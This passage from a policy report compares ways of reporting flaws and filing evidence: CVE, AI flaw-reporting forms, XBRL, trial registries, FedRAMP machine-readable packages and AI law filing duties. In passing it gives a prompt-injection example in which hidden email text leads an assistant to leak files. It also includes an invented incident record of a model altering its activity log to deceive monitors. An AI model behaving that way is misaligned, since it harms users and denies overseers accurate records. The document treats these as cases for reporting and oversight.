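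By then the NVD had already lost some of its standing. The inspector general surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed an open letter complaining about the database, and 75% of respondents had come to rely on it less. They were not a neutral group, but 80% still agreed that it offers information they can't get elsewhere.

### The funding scare of April 2025

In a separate crisis, MITRE confirmed on 15 April 2025 that government funding for the CVE programme would run out the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reports that the website would have stayed up, but without new CVE numbers.

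Late that night CISA extended the contract, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension was for 11 months. CISA later insisted that the near-lapse was caused by "a contract administration issue", not a lack of money. A lapse would have had much the same effect on users whatever the cause.

The programme's finances now look more secure. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Unnamed sources said the money appeared to have moved to a protected part of CISA's budget. The United States still pays for the whole programme, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants other governments to share the cost and have more say in how a successor is run.

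Now that funding is settled, CISA has turned to the quality of the records. In September 2026 it published a framework with suggested metrics, such as how often a record needs correcting after publication, but set no targets or deadlines. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, attributes the changes mainly to the growing number of flaws. A CVE number alone doesn't tell a company which products to check, so as NIST enriches a smaller share of the records, companies depend more on how well submitters fill them in.

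### AI flaws that already fit

Bugs in the ordinary software around a model already receive CVE numbers. If a bug in the program that serves Model M let one customer read another's conversations, the usual process would handle it from discovery to patch. An evaluation of the model itself would not detect the bug.

Other flaws are in the model's behaviour. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat distinguish these safety hazards from security flaws. In their invented example, a health chatbot gives plausible but dangerously wrong advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The code works as written, so there is no faulty line to correct.

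Some cases are in between. Suppose hidden text in an email made an AI assistant send private files to a stranger. The model's behaviour would be the cause, but the result would be an ordinary data leak, which CVSS can describe. Companies already have to decide how to classify such cases. Google's reward programme for AI flaws recognises four kinds of attack on a model's instructions but accepts reports of only three. Complaints about harmful content go through a different channel.

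### Following the chatbot through the same steps

The first difficulty is deciding what should get its own identifier. If two researchers describe the report-maker flaw in different words, the software's developer can trace both reports to the same faulty code and merge them. The chatbot's weakness can't be traced to particular code in this way. If the chatbot also gave bad advice about athletes' training routines, one developer might call that the same hazard and another might count it as a second. In the Red Hat example, the safety team decides that the celebrity problem is a new variant of a known hazard and gives it a new identifier. A company that grouped its variants together would list fewer hazards, so its product would appear safer.

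People may also disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw at all. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This makes sense for AI, because an answer that is unacceptable from a children's tutor may be fine from a research tool. But it means a developer with a looser policy has fewer flaws. Software has a milder form of this problem. Some CVSS raters in the experiment by Wunder and colleagues objected that a missing protective setting wasn't really a vulnerability.

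The chatbot's answer can also be hard to reproduce, because models usually have some randomness in their output. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer 6% of the time, an engineer who tries the question 20 times has a 29% chance of never seeing it. The engineer might then close an accurate report. A useful report would state how many attempts were made and how often the behaviour occurred.

The engineer also needs to test the right system. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version the user had, the user's location, and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

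CVSS can't give the chatbot a sensible score. Its formula measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. The bad advice reveals no secrets and alters no data, and the chatbot stays online. On a strict reading, all three values are zero:

```text
impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0)³) = 0
score  = 0, because CVSS gives 0 to any flaw with no impact
```

A chatbot that could kill someone would therefore rank below a minor bug in report-maker. Critics of CVSS had already complained that it ignores danger to human life when people use it for medical devices. A better scale for AI would have to consider how bad the harm is, how many people it might reach and how often it happens, and raters would probably disagree about all three. Sidhpurwala and colleagues instead propose recording the probability of the hazard for a given input, which is easier to measure but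 leaves out how much harm the answer would do.

The maker of report-maker can find out which versions have the flaw by looking for the faulty code in each one. The chatbot's developer has to repeat the test on every version, and a change to the filter or the instructions makes a new version even if the model stays the same. Competitors' chatbots may have the same flaw, since some weaknesses affect many companies' models. A search for a shared component, like the one for Log4j, wouldn't find every case.

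### What "fixed" means for a model

In the Red Hat example, the developer makes the chatbot's safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and instructs the chatbot to refer users to a doctor when they mention wellness trends. Version 1.3 of the system card then lists the hazard, the changes and the affected parts of the system.

This would be a helpful record, but a VEX-style status such as "fixed" promises too much. The changes make the dangerous answer less likely without proving that it can't happen. A record could include the evidence instead, as in this layout with invented results:

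```json
{
  "hazard_id": "ASH-2025-0142",
  "system": "ai-health-assistant",
  "tests": [
    {"version": "1.2", "dangerous_answers": 12, "attempts": 200},
    {"version": "1.3", "dangerous_answers": 0, "attempts": 200}
  ],
  "new_wordings_tested": true,
  "status": "reduced"
}
```

A result of 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, by the same Wilson formula that gave the interval for Model M's hacking score. If people asked 10,000 questions of this kind in a month, as many as 190 of the answers could still be dangerous. The "new_wordings_tested" field is there because a developer could pass the test by blocking only the questions in the original report. The developer should also check that the chatbot still answers harmless medical questions about famous people.

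Developers of online AI products can update them for everyone at once, whereas the makers of most software have to persuade each customer to install an update. AI developers can't do this for models that people have already downloaded.

### Where people report AI flaws now

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel to use for a particular flaw. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

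Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way. But the survey found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A researcher who discovers a problem in four companies' models therefore has to file four reports in different formats. Many will presumably stop after the first, and the other three companies may never hear about the problem.

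A software company has a strong reason to tell others about a flaw in a component they all use, because its own customers are at risk until everyone has updated. An AI developer gains much less by warning a rival. A shared format would make such warnings easier to send, but it wouldn't give developers more reason to send them.

### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI is the proposal from Longpre and colleagues for sending one report to everyone concerned. It accepts flaws of any kind, whether or not they have caused harm, an approach that draws on a 2025 paper led by Shayne Longpre. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

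1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the submission stops and the person is directed to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

The form requires only six fields, but people with more to report can fill in up to 30. This is a compromise between those who report flaws, who wanted a short form, and those who receive the reports, who wanted enough detail to investigate. People tend to guess or give up when a question has no "unknown" option. Security researchers who tried early versions with real flaws complained that some questions lacked one, so the designers added it.

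The software turns the answers into JSON-LD, a form of JSON that helps separate databases link their terms. It suggests recipients based on the affected system, and the user chooses which of them get the report. The user can also download the file and send it directly. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But this also means outsiders can't study the reports together unless the recipients publish them.

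Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports. But FLARE-AI was still a demo in June 2026, and no results yet show whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It is also voluntary and doesn't produce the incident reports that some laws require.

### Databases and identifiers for AI

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts and publishes reports about any developer's AI system. Its form asks for less than the OECD's, which covers more kinds of information than any other existing form in the survey. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wants a common framework for comparing AI incidents across countries. This framework focuses more on what happened and who was harmed than on helping an engineer reproduce the problem.

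Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose identifiers modelled on CVE numbers. An AI Safety Hazard (ASH) number contains the year and a running count, as in ASH-2025-0142. A companion format called HeX would record which hazards people have reported and which the developer has fixed, much as VEX does for security flaws.

| Scheme | What it covers | Fields (required) | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
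| Forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | The company's own systems | 7–20 (4–9) | In use, with little sharing between developers |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system | 13–19 (6) | In use, with public reports |
| OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any AI system | 29 (7) | Published, voluntary |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any AI system | 17–30 (6) | Demo, with some recipients committed |
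| ASH and HeX | Safety hazards in models and systems | Not fixed | Proposal |

None of these is a common reference the way CVE is. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting. ASH numbers appear to exist only in the examples in the proposal for them.

The Red Hat proposal originally called for a committee to manage the numbers. Since no such body exists, the proposal is now for each developer to assign its own, with the acknowledged risk of overlapping numbers and confusion. Two companies could easily use ASH-2025-0142 for unrelated hazards. Adding the company's name to the number would be a simple fix for that part of the problem.

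It would be much harder to recognise when two companies' numbers refer to the same weakness. Someone would have to read both reports, test the behaviour on both models and decide whether the cases were similar enough to link. This is skilled work, like the enrichment that overwhelmed NIST, and no AI developer or government has yet offered to pay for it.

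## Structured filings in finance, medicine and cloud security

The formats described so far are voluntary for AI developers. In three other fields, an authority has made structured records compulsory, or has tried to. The US stock market regulator requires companies to label the figures in their accounts so that software can read them. US law requires the people who run many clinical trials to state in advance what they will measure. The US government is pressing companies that sell it cloud services to replace written security plans with structured data.

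### How XBRL labels a figure

Listed American companies send an annual report, the 10-K, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2009 the SEC began requiring them to tag the figures in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), starting with the largest companies. Suppose an invented company had revenue of $412 million in 2025. In simplified form, the tagged sentence looks like this:

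```html
Revenue was $<ix:nonFraction
  name="us-gaap:Revenues"
  contextRef="year-2025"
  unitRef="usd"
  scale="6"
  decimals="-6">412</ix:nonFraction> million.
```

Someone reading the report in a browser sees only "Revenue was $412 million," but software can also read the rest of the markup. The name comes from an official list of American accounting terms. "contextRef" points to another part of the file, which identifies the company and the period. The scale of 6 means that the program should add six zeros, and "decimals" shows that the company rounded to the nearest million.

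Inline XBRL puts the data inside the web page, so people and machines can read the same document (CFA Institute, 2018). Mamirov and colleagues proposed a separate JSON file alongside each model card, but the two can become inconsistent when someone updates only one. An AI developer that publishes its system card as a web page could instead tag the test results within that page.

Tags can still be wrong. If someone typed 3 instead of 6 for the scale, the page would look the same but a program would read the revenue as $412,000. The file would be valid, because 3 is a permitted value. A comparison with last year's revenue would probably catch the mistake, but the company's auditor doesn't have to check the tags. Companies can also create their own tags for items missing from the official list, and a program may be unable to match those with comparable items.

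### Did the tags help smaller investors?

Large investment firms could already pay people or data suppliers to copy figures out of company reports. One hope for XBRL was that free, ready-made data would let smaller investors catch up.

The early market evidence was discouraging. Because the SEC phased in the rule, researchers could compare companies that had started tagging with companies that hadn't. Their measures included the bid-ask spread, the gap between a dealer's buying price for a share and the higher selling price. Dealers widen this gap when they suspect that the other party knows more. In the year after companies began tagging, spreads around their annual reports widened relative to the comparison group, and trading fell, particularly in small trades. A likely explanation is that the biggest investors were the first to make good use of the new data, which increased their advantage.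 The effect seemed to shrink in later years.

Other early research found that share prices were less volatile after tagging began. But the first companies started tagging in the aftermath of the financial crisis, when price movements were unusual anyway, so none of the early market results is very reliable.

*Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) found more of what the SEC had hoped for. After the rule, small institutions' responses to annual reports improved more than those of large institutions on three measures: trading volume, speed of response and whether the institution traded immediately after the filing. Small institutions' choice of shares around the filing date also improved more.

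Both results can be right. A small institution may have an analyst who can download a table of figures and a program to process it, while someone buying 50 shares at home probably has neither. Institutions also had time to learn. Machine-readable data seems to have eventually helped small professional investors, but that doesn't mean it helped the general public. AI test records that only researchers know how to query may likewise help researchers but not the public.

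### More numbers in the footnotes

Companies first tagged the main figures in their accounts. A later rule required them to tag each number in the footnotes, which explain things such as debts, pensions and lawsuits. The rule changed how companies presented the footnotes but not what they had to disclose.

Blankespoor (2012), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to start detailed tagging. She compared these companies with others that weren't yet required to tag in detail, and two other methods produced the same result. The increase was often larger where detailed information mattered more to investors, and smaller at companies that already got a lot of attention. The pattern across different types of footnote suggested that companies were responding to both regulators and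 other readers.

This is unusually direct evidence that a format can change what companies disclose. Companies had always been free to leave these figures out, and they started including them when the figures became easier to find and compare, though some of the added figures could be trivial. Reuel and colleagues showed that AI test reports have gaps but gave no evidence that developers would fill them. Blankespoor's result suggests that some would, although OpenAI and Anthropic might respond less than smaller developers because so many people already read what they publish.

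The SEC also used the data itself. CFA Institute describes software for comparing the sector and risk profiles of selected companies and saving the searches. The agency also republishes the tagged figures as tables that analysts can open in Excel. There are too many to download in full, and a lack of awareness had limited their use.

The large number of readers who had a use for the figures probably made the difference. An investor who spots something in a 10-K before everyone else can make money from it, but nobody gets a comparable reward for noticing that Model M's developer left out the number of attempts.

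AI safety evidence also lacks the foundations XBRL was built on. Accountants had spent decades agreeing on what counts as revenue, and auditors were already checking the totals, so two companies' revenue figures are roughly comparable even before anyone tags them. Two scores on hacking tests often aren't. Tagging would also save less work, because an analyst could read all the leading AI laboratories' system cards in a few weeks, whereas thousands of companies file annual reports.

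### Naming the outcome before the trial

A clinical trial can measure many things, and the people running it usually want the treatment to work. If they decide which measurement matters most after seeing the results, they can choose one that came out well. Registration is meant to prevent this. Before the first patient joins, the researchers publish the main thing they will measure, called the primary outcome, and when they will measure it.

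Here is a simplified entry for an invented trial of a heart drug:

```json
{
  "trial": "example-heart-study",
  "registered": "2010-03-01",
  "first_patient": "2010-06-15",
  "primary_outcome": "heart attack, stroke or death within 5 years",
  "secondary_outcomes": [
    "blood pressure at 1 year",
    "days in hospital over 5 years",
    "quality of life at 5 years"
  ],
  "last_measurement": "2016-06-15",
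  "results_due": "2017-06-15",
  "results_posted": null
}
```

Suppose the drug does nothing at all. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, each outcome has a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of them would do so is:

```text
 4 outcomes:   1 − 0.95^4   = 0.185, or about 19%
10 outcomes:   1 − 0.95^10  = 0.401, or about 40%
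```

Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat. But a team that measured ten outcomes and reported only the best one could still easily make a useless drug look promising. A reader who saw a paper reporting that the drug improves quality of life could check the registry entry above, see that the trial was meant to measure heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and ask about those results.

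The US public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after that year. It covered all 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had supported between 1970 and 2012. Trials qualified if they had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year, involved adults, and had cardiovascular risk, disease or death as their primary outcome.

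Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. If the underlying success rate had stayed the same, the chance of a difference this large would be less than one in a thousand.

That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that registration was the cause, because this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Heart patients were getting much better treatment by 2000 than in 1970, so a new drug had less room to improve on it. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other possible explanations. They found that the share of trials using a placebo rather than another treatment had not changed, and that industry co-sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result.

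Registration probably explains some of the fall, because it removes a known way of getting false positives. It is impossible to tell from 55 trials how much it explains, or which of the 17 earlier successes were false.

Registration also helps outsiders find missing results, a benefit that depends more on the structure of the data. US law also requires the people responsible for many trials to post their results, generally within a year of last measuring the primary outcome, and allows fines if they don't. Many trials have missed the deadline. Because each registered trial has a dated entry, anyone can write a program that lists the overdue ones, including the invented heart study. Without the entry, outsiders might never learn that the trial had taken place.

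AI tests are quite similar to clinical trials in this respect, although the temptation is usually the opposite. A developer testing for dangerous abilities may prefer a low score and can choose among many settings. Model M's developer could run the 60 hacking tasks with five scaffolds and publish the result from the weakest. Some researchers have proposed registering AI tests in advance, and an entry that fixed the scaffold, the number of attempts and the pass mark of 27 would make such selective reporting harder.

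The developer could still cheat by secretly running the test before registering it. A drug company would find this very difficult, because a heart trial takes years and needs thousands of patients, many doctors and an ethics committee. An AI developer can run 60 hacking tasks overnight, look at the score, and register the test in the morning. A registry for AI would therefore need some control over access to the test, for example by having an outside evaluator keep the tasks until the developer had registered its plan.

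### Security plans and OSCAL

The third case is still in progress and involves several leading AI companies. FedRAMP is a US government programme, started in 2011, that vets cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to vet them from scratch. A company on its traditional route, known as Rev5, writes a security plan that addresses each of a long list of security controls, such as managing passwords or scanning for known flaws. An independent assessor checks the controls, and officials read the documents.

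According to a January 2026 FedRAMP proposal, NIST reviewed federal agencies' security plans in 1990 and wondered whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP considers the plans companies write now to be at best slightly better than a template NIST published in 1998.

OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) was supposed to change this. It is NIST's machine-readable format for the list of controls, a company's account of how it meets them, and the assessor's findings. Here is a much simplified example for an invented cloud service:

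```json
{
  "system-security-plan": {
    "control-id": "ra-5",
    "title": "Vulnerability scanning",
    "parameter": {"scan-frequency": "every 30 days"},
    "implemented-by": "automatic scanner"
  },
  "assessment-results": {
    "control-id": "ra-5",
    "evidence": "scan logs, January to June 2026",
    "status": "not-satisfied",
    "remarks": "No scan in April"
  }
}
```

Both parts use the same control number, "ra-5", so software can compare the company's promise with what the assessor found. An agency could ask which of its cloud suppliers failed ra-5 or scan less than once a week.

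Work on OSCAL began in 2016 according to FedRAMP, or in 2018 according to OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026). Version 1.0.0 came out in 2021, and FedRAMP received its first OSCAL submissions in 2022. Interest then collapsed, and although FedRAMP processed more than 100 traditional authorisations in 2025, none of the submissions used OSCAL.

FedRAMP attributes the lack of OSCAL submissions to a chicken-and-egg problem. Agencies had no reason to buy software that could read OSCAL when nobody was sending it, and companies had no reason to produce OSCAL files when officials would read a Word document anyway. The format was good, free and officially backed, but after four years it was still not widely adopted.

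### Reviews got faster without the format

In October 2024, FedRAMP's final review was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and almost 90 services were waiting. By September 2025 the programme had cleared the backlog and cut the final review to under 30 days, according to FedRAMP (2025). In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said authorisation took about five weeks, as reported in Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025).

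The agency linked the improvement to FedRAMP 20x, a new route it had announced in March that relies on automated evidence. But 20x can't account for most of it, because in that fiscal year FedRAMP granted 131 authorisations on the traditional route and 13 in the 20x pilot. FedRAMP itself describes a simpler cause. Managers moved nearly all the staff onto the backlog and narrowed the final review, so reviewers stopped trying to eliminate every risk and concentrated on whether agencies had the information to make their own decisions.

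The figures show that the narrower review was quicker, but not whether it was better or let more problems through. A fair test of machine-readable evidence would compare how long reviewers take over each kind of package and how many serious weaknesses they find.

Automation may have helped companies produce evidence in the first 20x pilot, but FedRAMP still needed people to judge it. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025 and reviewed 13 of them during that phase. MeriTalk reported that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an audience there had been too many submissions and that "too many of them were not good enough". He had 28 employees left, after losing more than 50 in a year, and half the previous budget.

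### The deadline that moved

In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed requiring new applicants on the traditional route to submit machine-readable packages from 30 September 2026, with no exceptions. Existing services would lose their certification a year later if they hadn't switched. As a milder incentive, FedRAMP proposed moving machine-readable packages to the front of the queue until the deadline and raising the target for reviewing other packages from 30 days to 90.

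FedRAMP allowed formats other than OSCAL. Any five certified companies could agree on a public format of their own, and FedRAMP would drop an approved format if nobody adopted it within a year.

Most public comments expressed deep concern about the complexity, and nearly all asked for more time. FedRAMP backed down in March and published its final rules in June.

| | January proposal | March response | Final rules |
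|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Full machine-readable packages for everyone | Full packages only for Class D, the most sensitive services; mostly semi-structured text for others | Simplified JSON in place of Word and Excel, with OSCAL as an option in some cases |
| New applicants | 30 September 2026 | 1 January 2027, or 1 May for Class D | 1 January 2027 |
| Existing services | First annual assessment after 30 September 2026; loss of certification from 30 September 2027 | First annual assessment after 1 November 2027 | In stages; 1 August 2027 for the main security record, with a grace period until the next independent assessment |

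The March dates come from FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), and the final dates from FedRAMP's *Rev5 Deadlines*. A company that misses the end of a grace period will lose its certification. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the traditional route will close to new applications after 11 June 2027, and existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

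By early December 2026, no company had lost a certification for filing its security plan in Word. It isn't clear that FedRAMP could carry out the threat on a large scale, because more than 500 services hold traditional certifications and agencies depend on them. A regulator that threatened to withdraw a widely used AI model over its paperwork would have the same difficulty.

FedRAMP has also decided not to build the software that companies will need. It estimated that building it would take several years and at least three to five times its budget, so it is relying on industry and non-profits such as the OSCAL Foundation. To help with reading the filings, FedRAMP (2026) proposed in its May draft that agencies must have tools that can handle both OSCAL and JSON.

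### Measurements in place of descriptions

The 20x route changes the evidence as well as the file. Companies report on Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes such as restricting network traffic or replacing passwords with safer ways to log in. A traditional plan might contain the sentence "We restrict network traffic to what each machine needs." Under 20x, a program could read the firewall settings and produce something like this invented record:

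```json
{
  "indicator": "KSI-CNA-RNT",
  "checked_at": "2026-11-30T06:00:00Z",
  "source": "firewall settings",
  "machines_checked": 240,
  "machines_restricted": 238
}
```

The sentence was probably true when someone wrote it, but the record shows that two machines are exposed this morning. FedRAMP calls this kind of evidence "deterministic telemetry", meaning verifiable data that is taken directly from the system and that another check would reproduce. Text from a generative AI model doesn't count, even if it sounds accurate. Telemetry is much harder to falsify than the signed form that the White House budget office stopped requiring from software suppliers in January, although a company could still leave its least secure machines out of the check.

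FedRAMP treats validity, completeness and truth separately. In July it released a free browser-based checker that tests whether a file follows the published schema (FedRAMP, 2026). The applicant remains responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the whole package, even if it hired someone else to prepare it. It must also have checked within the previous seven days that the package matches the current state of its service (FedRAMP, 2026). This is a big improvement on the six-month-old evidence that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complained about.

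The new rules also try to fix a problem that no file format would have solved. FedRAMP used to set minimum values for many controls, and it found that almost no company tried to exceed them in its security plan. If the rule was to do something every 30 days, companies committed to every 30 days, even when their ordinary commercial service did it daily. FedRAMP has now removed most of these values, so each company must state what it does, and agencies can compare the answers. The scan frequency in the OSCAL example would then be the company's actual frequency instead of the same minimum for everyone.

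This could fail if agencies don't compare the answers, because a company could then choose a weak value without consequences.

### Who has a 20x certification

On 3 November, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to complete the full 20x process for Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. Seven services had the entry-level Class A certification by then. Another 26 or so had certifications from the pilots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, and nearly 100 products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

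Eight full certifications is few compared with the 500 or more on the traditional route, but applications for Class A had opened only in August and those for Classes B and C at the end of that month. The number of applications in the pipeline is a better sign of interest. Companies ignored OSCAL when it was an extra way to submit the same plan, but they are now applying in large numbers for a route that requires machine-readable evidence. Most applicants probably care less about the format than about direct access to the government market, which 20x can give them without the agency sponsor that the traditional route usually requires.

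FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot services widely, but admits it lacks the data to demonstrate this. The certification counts also don't show that 20x services suffer fewer security breaches, the result that would matter most.

Many AI companies take part in FedRAMP, and for some purposes it is a ready-made model for AI safety evidence. Its checks could cover who has access to a model's weights, or whether the machines used for a hacking test can reach the internet. A program that checked the network settings before each run would have had a good chance of finding the open connection that let Claude models into real companies' systems.

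A certificate for ChatGPT covers the security of the service but doesn't show whether the model would help someone attack a power station. A program can read a firewall setting directly, but a score for hacking ability comes from an experiment, and an expert still has to judge whether the experiment was good.

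## What AI laws ask developers to file

AI safety laws in the EU, California and New York list topics that a developer must cover and mostly leave the layout to the developer. None of the main AI safety laws has a rule comparable to FedRAMP's, which from January 2027 requires new applicants on its traditional route to file their security plans as JSON instead of Word documents.

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest duties apply to developers that use at least 10^25 computing operations to train a general-purpose model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set their thresholds at 10^26 operations.

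| Duty | What the rules fix | Who sees the filing | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation for high-risk systems | Topics | Authorities, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU: Model Documentation Form | A form, which developers may choose to use | Authorities, on request; customers see part of it | Same |
| EU: Safety and Security Model Report | Topics | The EU AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Same |
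| EU: incident reports | Topics and deadlines | The EU AI Office | Same |
| California and New York: safety framework and transparency report | Topics | Everyone | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California and New York: summaries of risks from internal use | Subject and schedule | A state office, in confidence | Same |
| California and New York: incident reports | Four items and a deadline | A state office, in confidence | Same |
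| New York: disclosure statement | A form set by the state | A state office, which publishes a list of filers | $1,000 a day |

The state fines apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but neither state sets a fine for failing to do so.

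### Forms and reports in the EU

Annex IV of the AI Act lists what a high-risk system's technical documentation must contain, including the system's purpose, design, training data, test results and risk management. The provider must write the documentation before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU legislators provisionally agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

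Some of the same information would fit in an AI bill of materials. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies overlaps between the G7's voluntary elements for these records and Annex IV of the EU AI Act. A company that kept an AI bill of materials could reuse parts of it in its Annex IV documentation, though the EU doesn't require one.

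The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its Model Documentation Form is the closest thing to a schema in any of these laws. The form has fields for the model's name, release date, size, licence, training data and energy use. It also has fields for proof of the model's identity, such as a hash, and for any earlier model it came from. Marks beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. But the form is designed for people to fill in and has a lot of free text, so software could check little more than whether each field is filled in.

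The developer reports safety tests in the Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to describe its risk assessments and their results, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case. Model M's developer could meet the requirement with either the GSN argument from earlier or 80 pages of prose.

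*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026.

The code also resembles a testing rule in some ways. It says developers should normally bring in independent evaluators for a new model, and it recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Where security allows, the evaluators may also need a version of the model with minimal safeguards. These provisions should make the reports more informative, but companies still choose many of their own tests, so two reports may contain no comparable scores.

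### Public reports in California and New York

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their safety frameworks. Developers can comply by including all this information in a system card.

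The legislature declared in the same bill that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Model M's developer could probably comply by writing that the model "remained below our threshold for cyber risk", without giving the score, the number of attempts or the scaffold.

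A California filing for Model M might not have to discuss the model's main hacking risk. California's law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the attack could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Model M's safety case was about a person using the model to break into critical infrastructure, and on a plain reading, that person's involvement takes the attack outside the definition. The EU code covers cyber offence more broadly, so a developer could have to analyse this risk under the code but be free to omit it from the California filing.

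The safety framework gives the law more force because a large developer must publish one and can be fined for breaking the commitments in it. If the framework commits the company to writing a safety case before each release, skipping one would be a violation. The company can weaken the commitment, but it has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could also avoid making a specific commitment by keeping the framework vague from the start.

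California also has a redaction rule that resembles CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information. A developer may redact a document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A record that wrongly listed "internet_access" as false because of an unnoticed network fault would probably be exempt.

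New York copied most of California's requirements. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires frameworks to describe the company's approach "in detail", which California's law does not. It also requires a disclosure statement in whatever form the state's new AI office prescribes. This statement is for now the only filing with an official form, and it covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts but includes no safety evidence.

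### Reporting an incident

The three systems differ most in what they require after something goes wrong.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
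| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Chain of events, root cause, patterns found in monitoring, corrective measures |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

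The states' four items would make a very short data record. Here is one for an invented incident involving Model M:

```json
{
  "incident_date": "2027-02-03",
  "why_it_qualifies": "Model deceived its monitors, raising catastrophic risk",
  "description": "Model M altered its activity log during a coding task.",
  "internal_use": true
}
```

The list doesn't include the model's version, how the developer noticed the problem, how often it occurred or what the developer did next. A state can ask for more on its form, and a sensible developer would volunteer some of this information. But software couldn't reliably group reports by model version, or determine whether a fix worked, using only the items the laws require.

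The definition of an incident may matter more than the fields in the report. California and New York count four things as incidents: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that leads to death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

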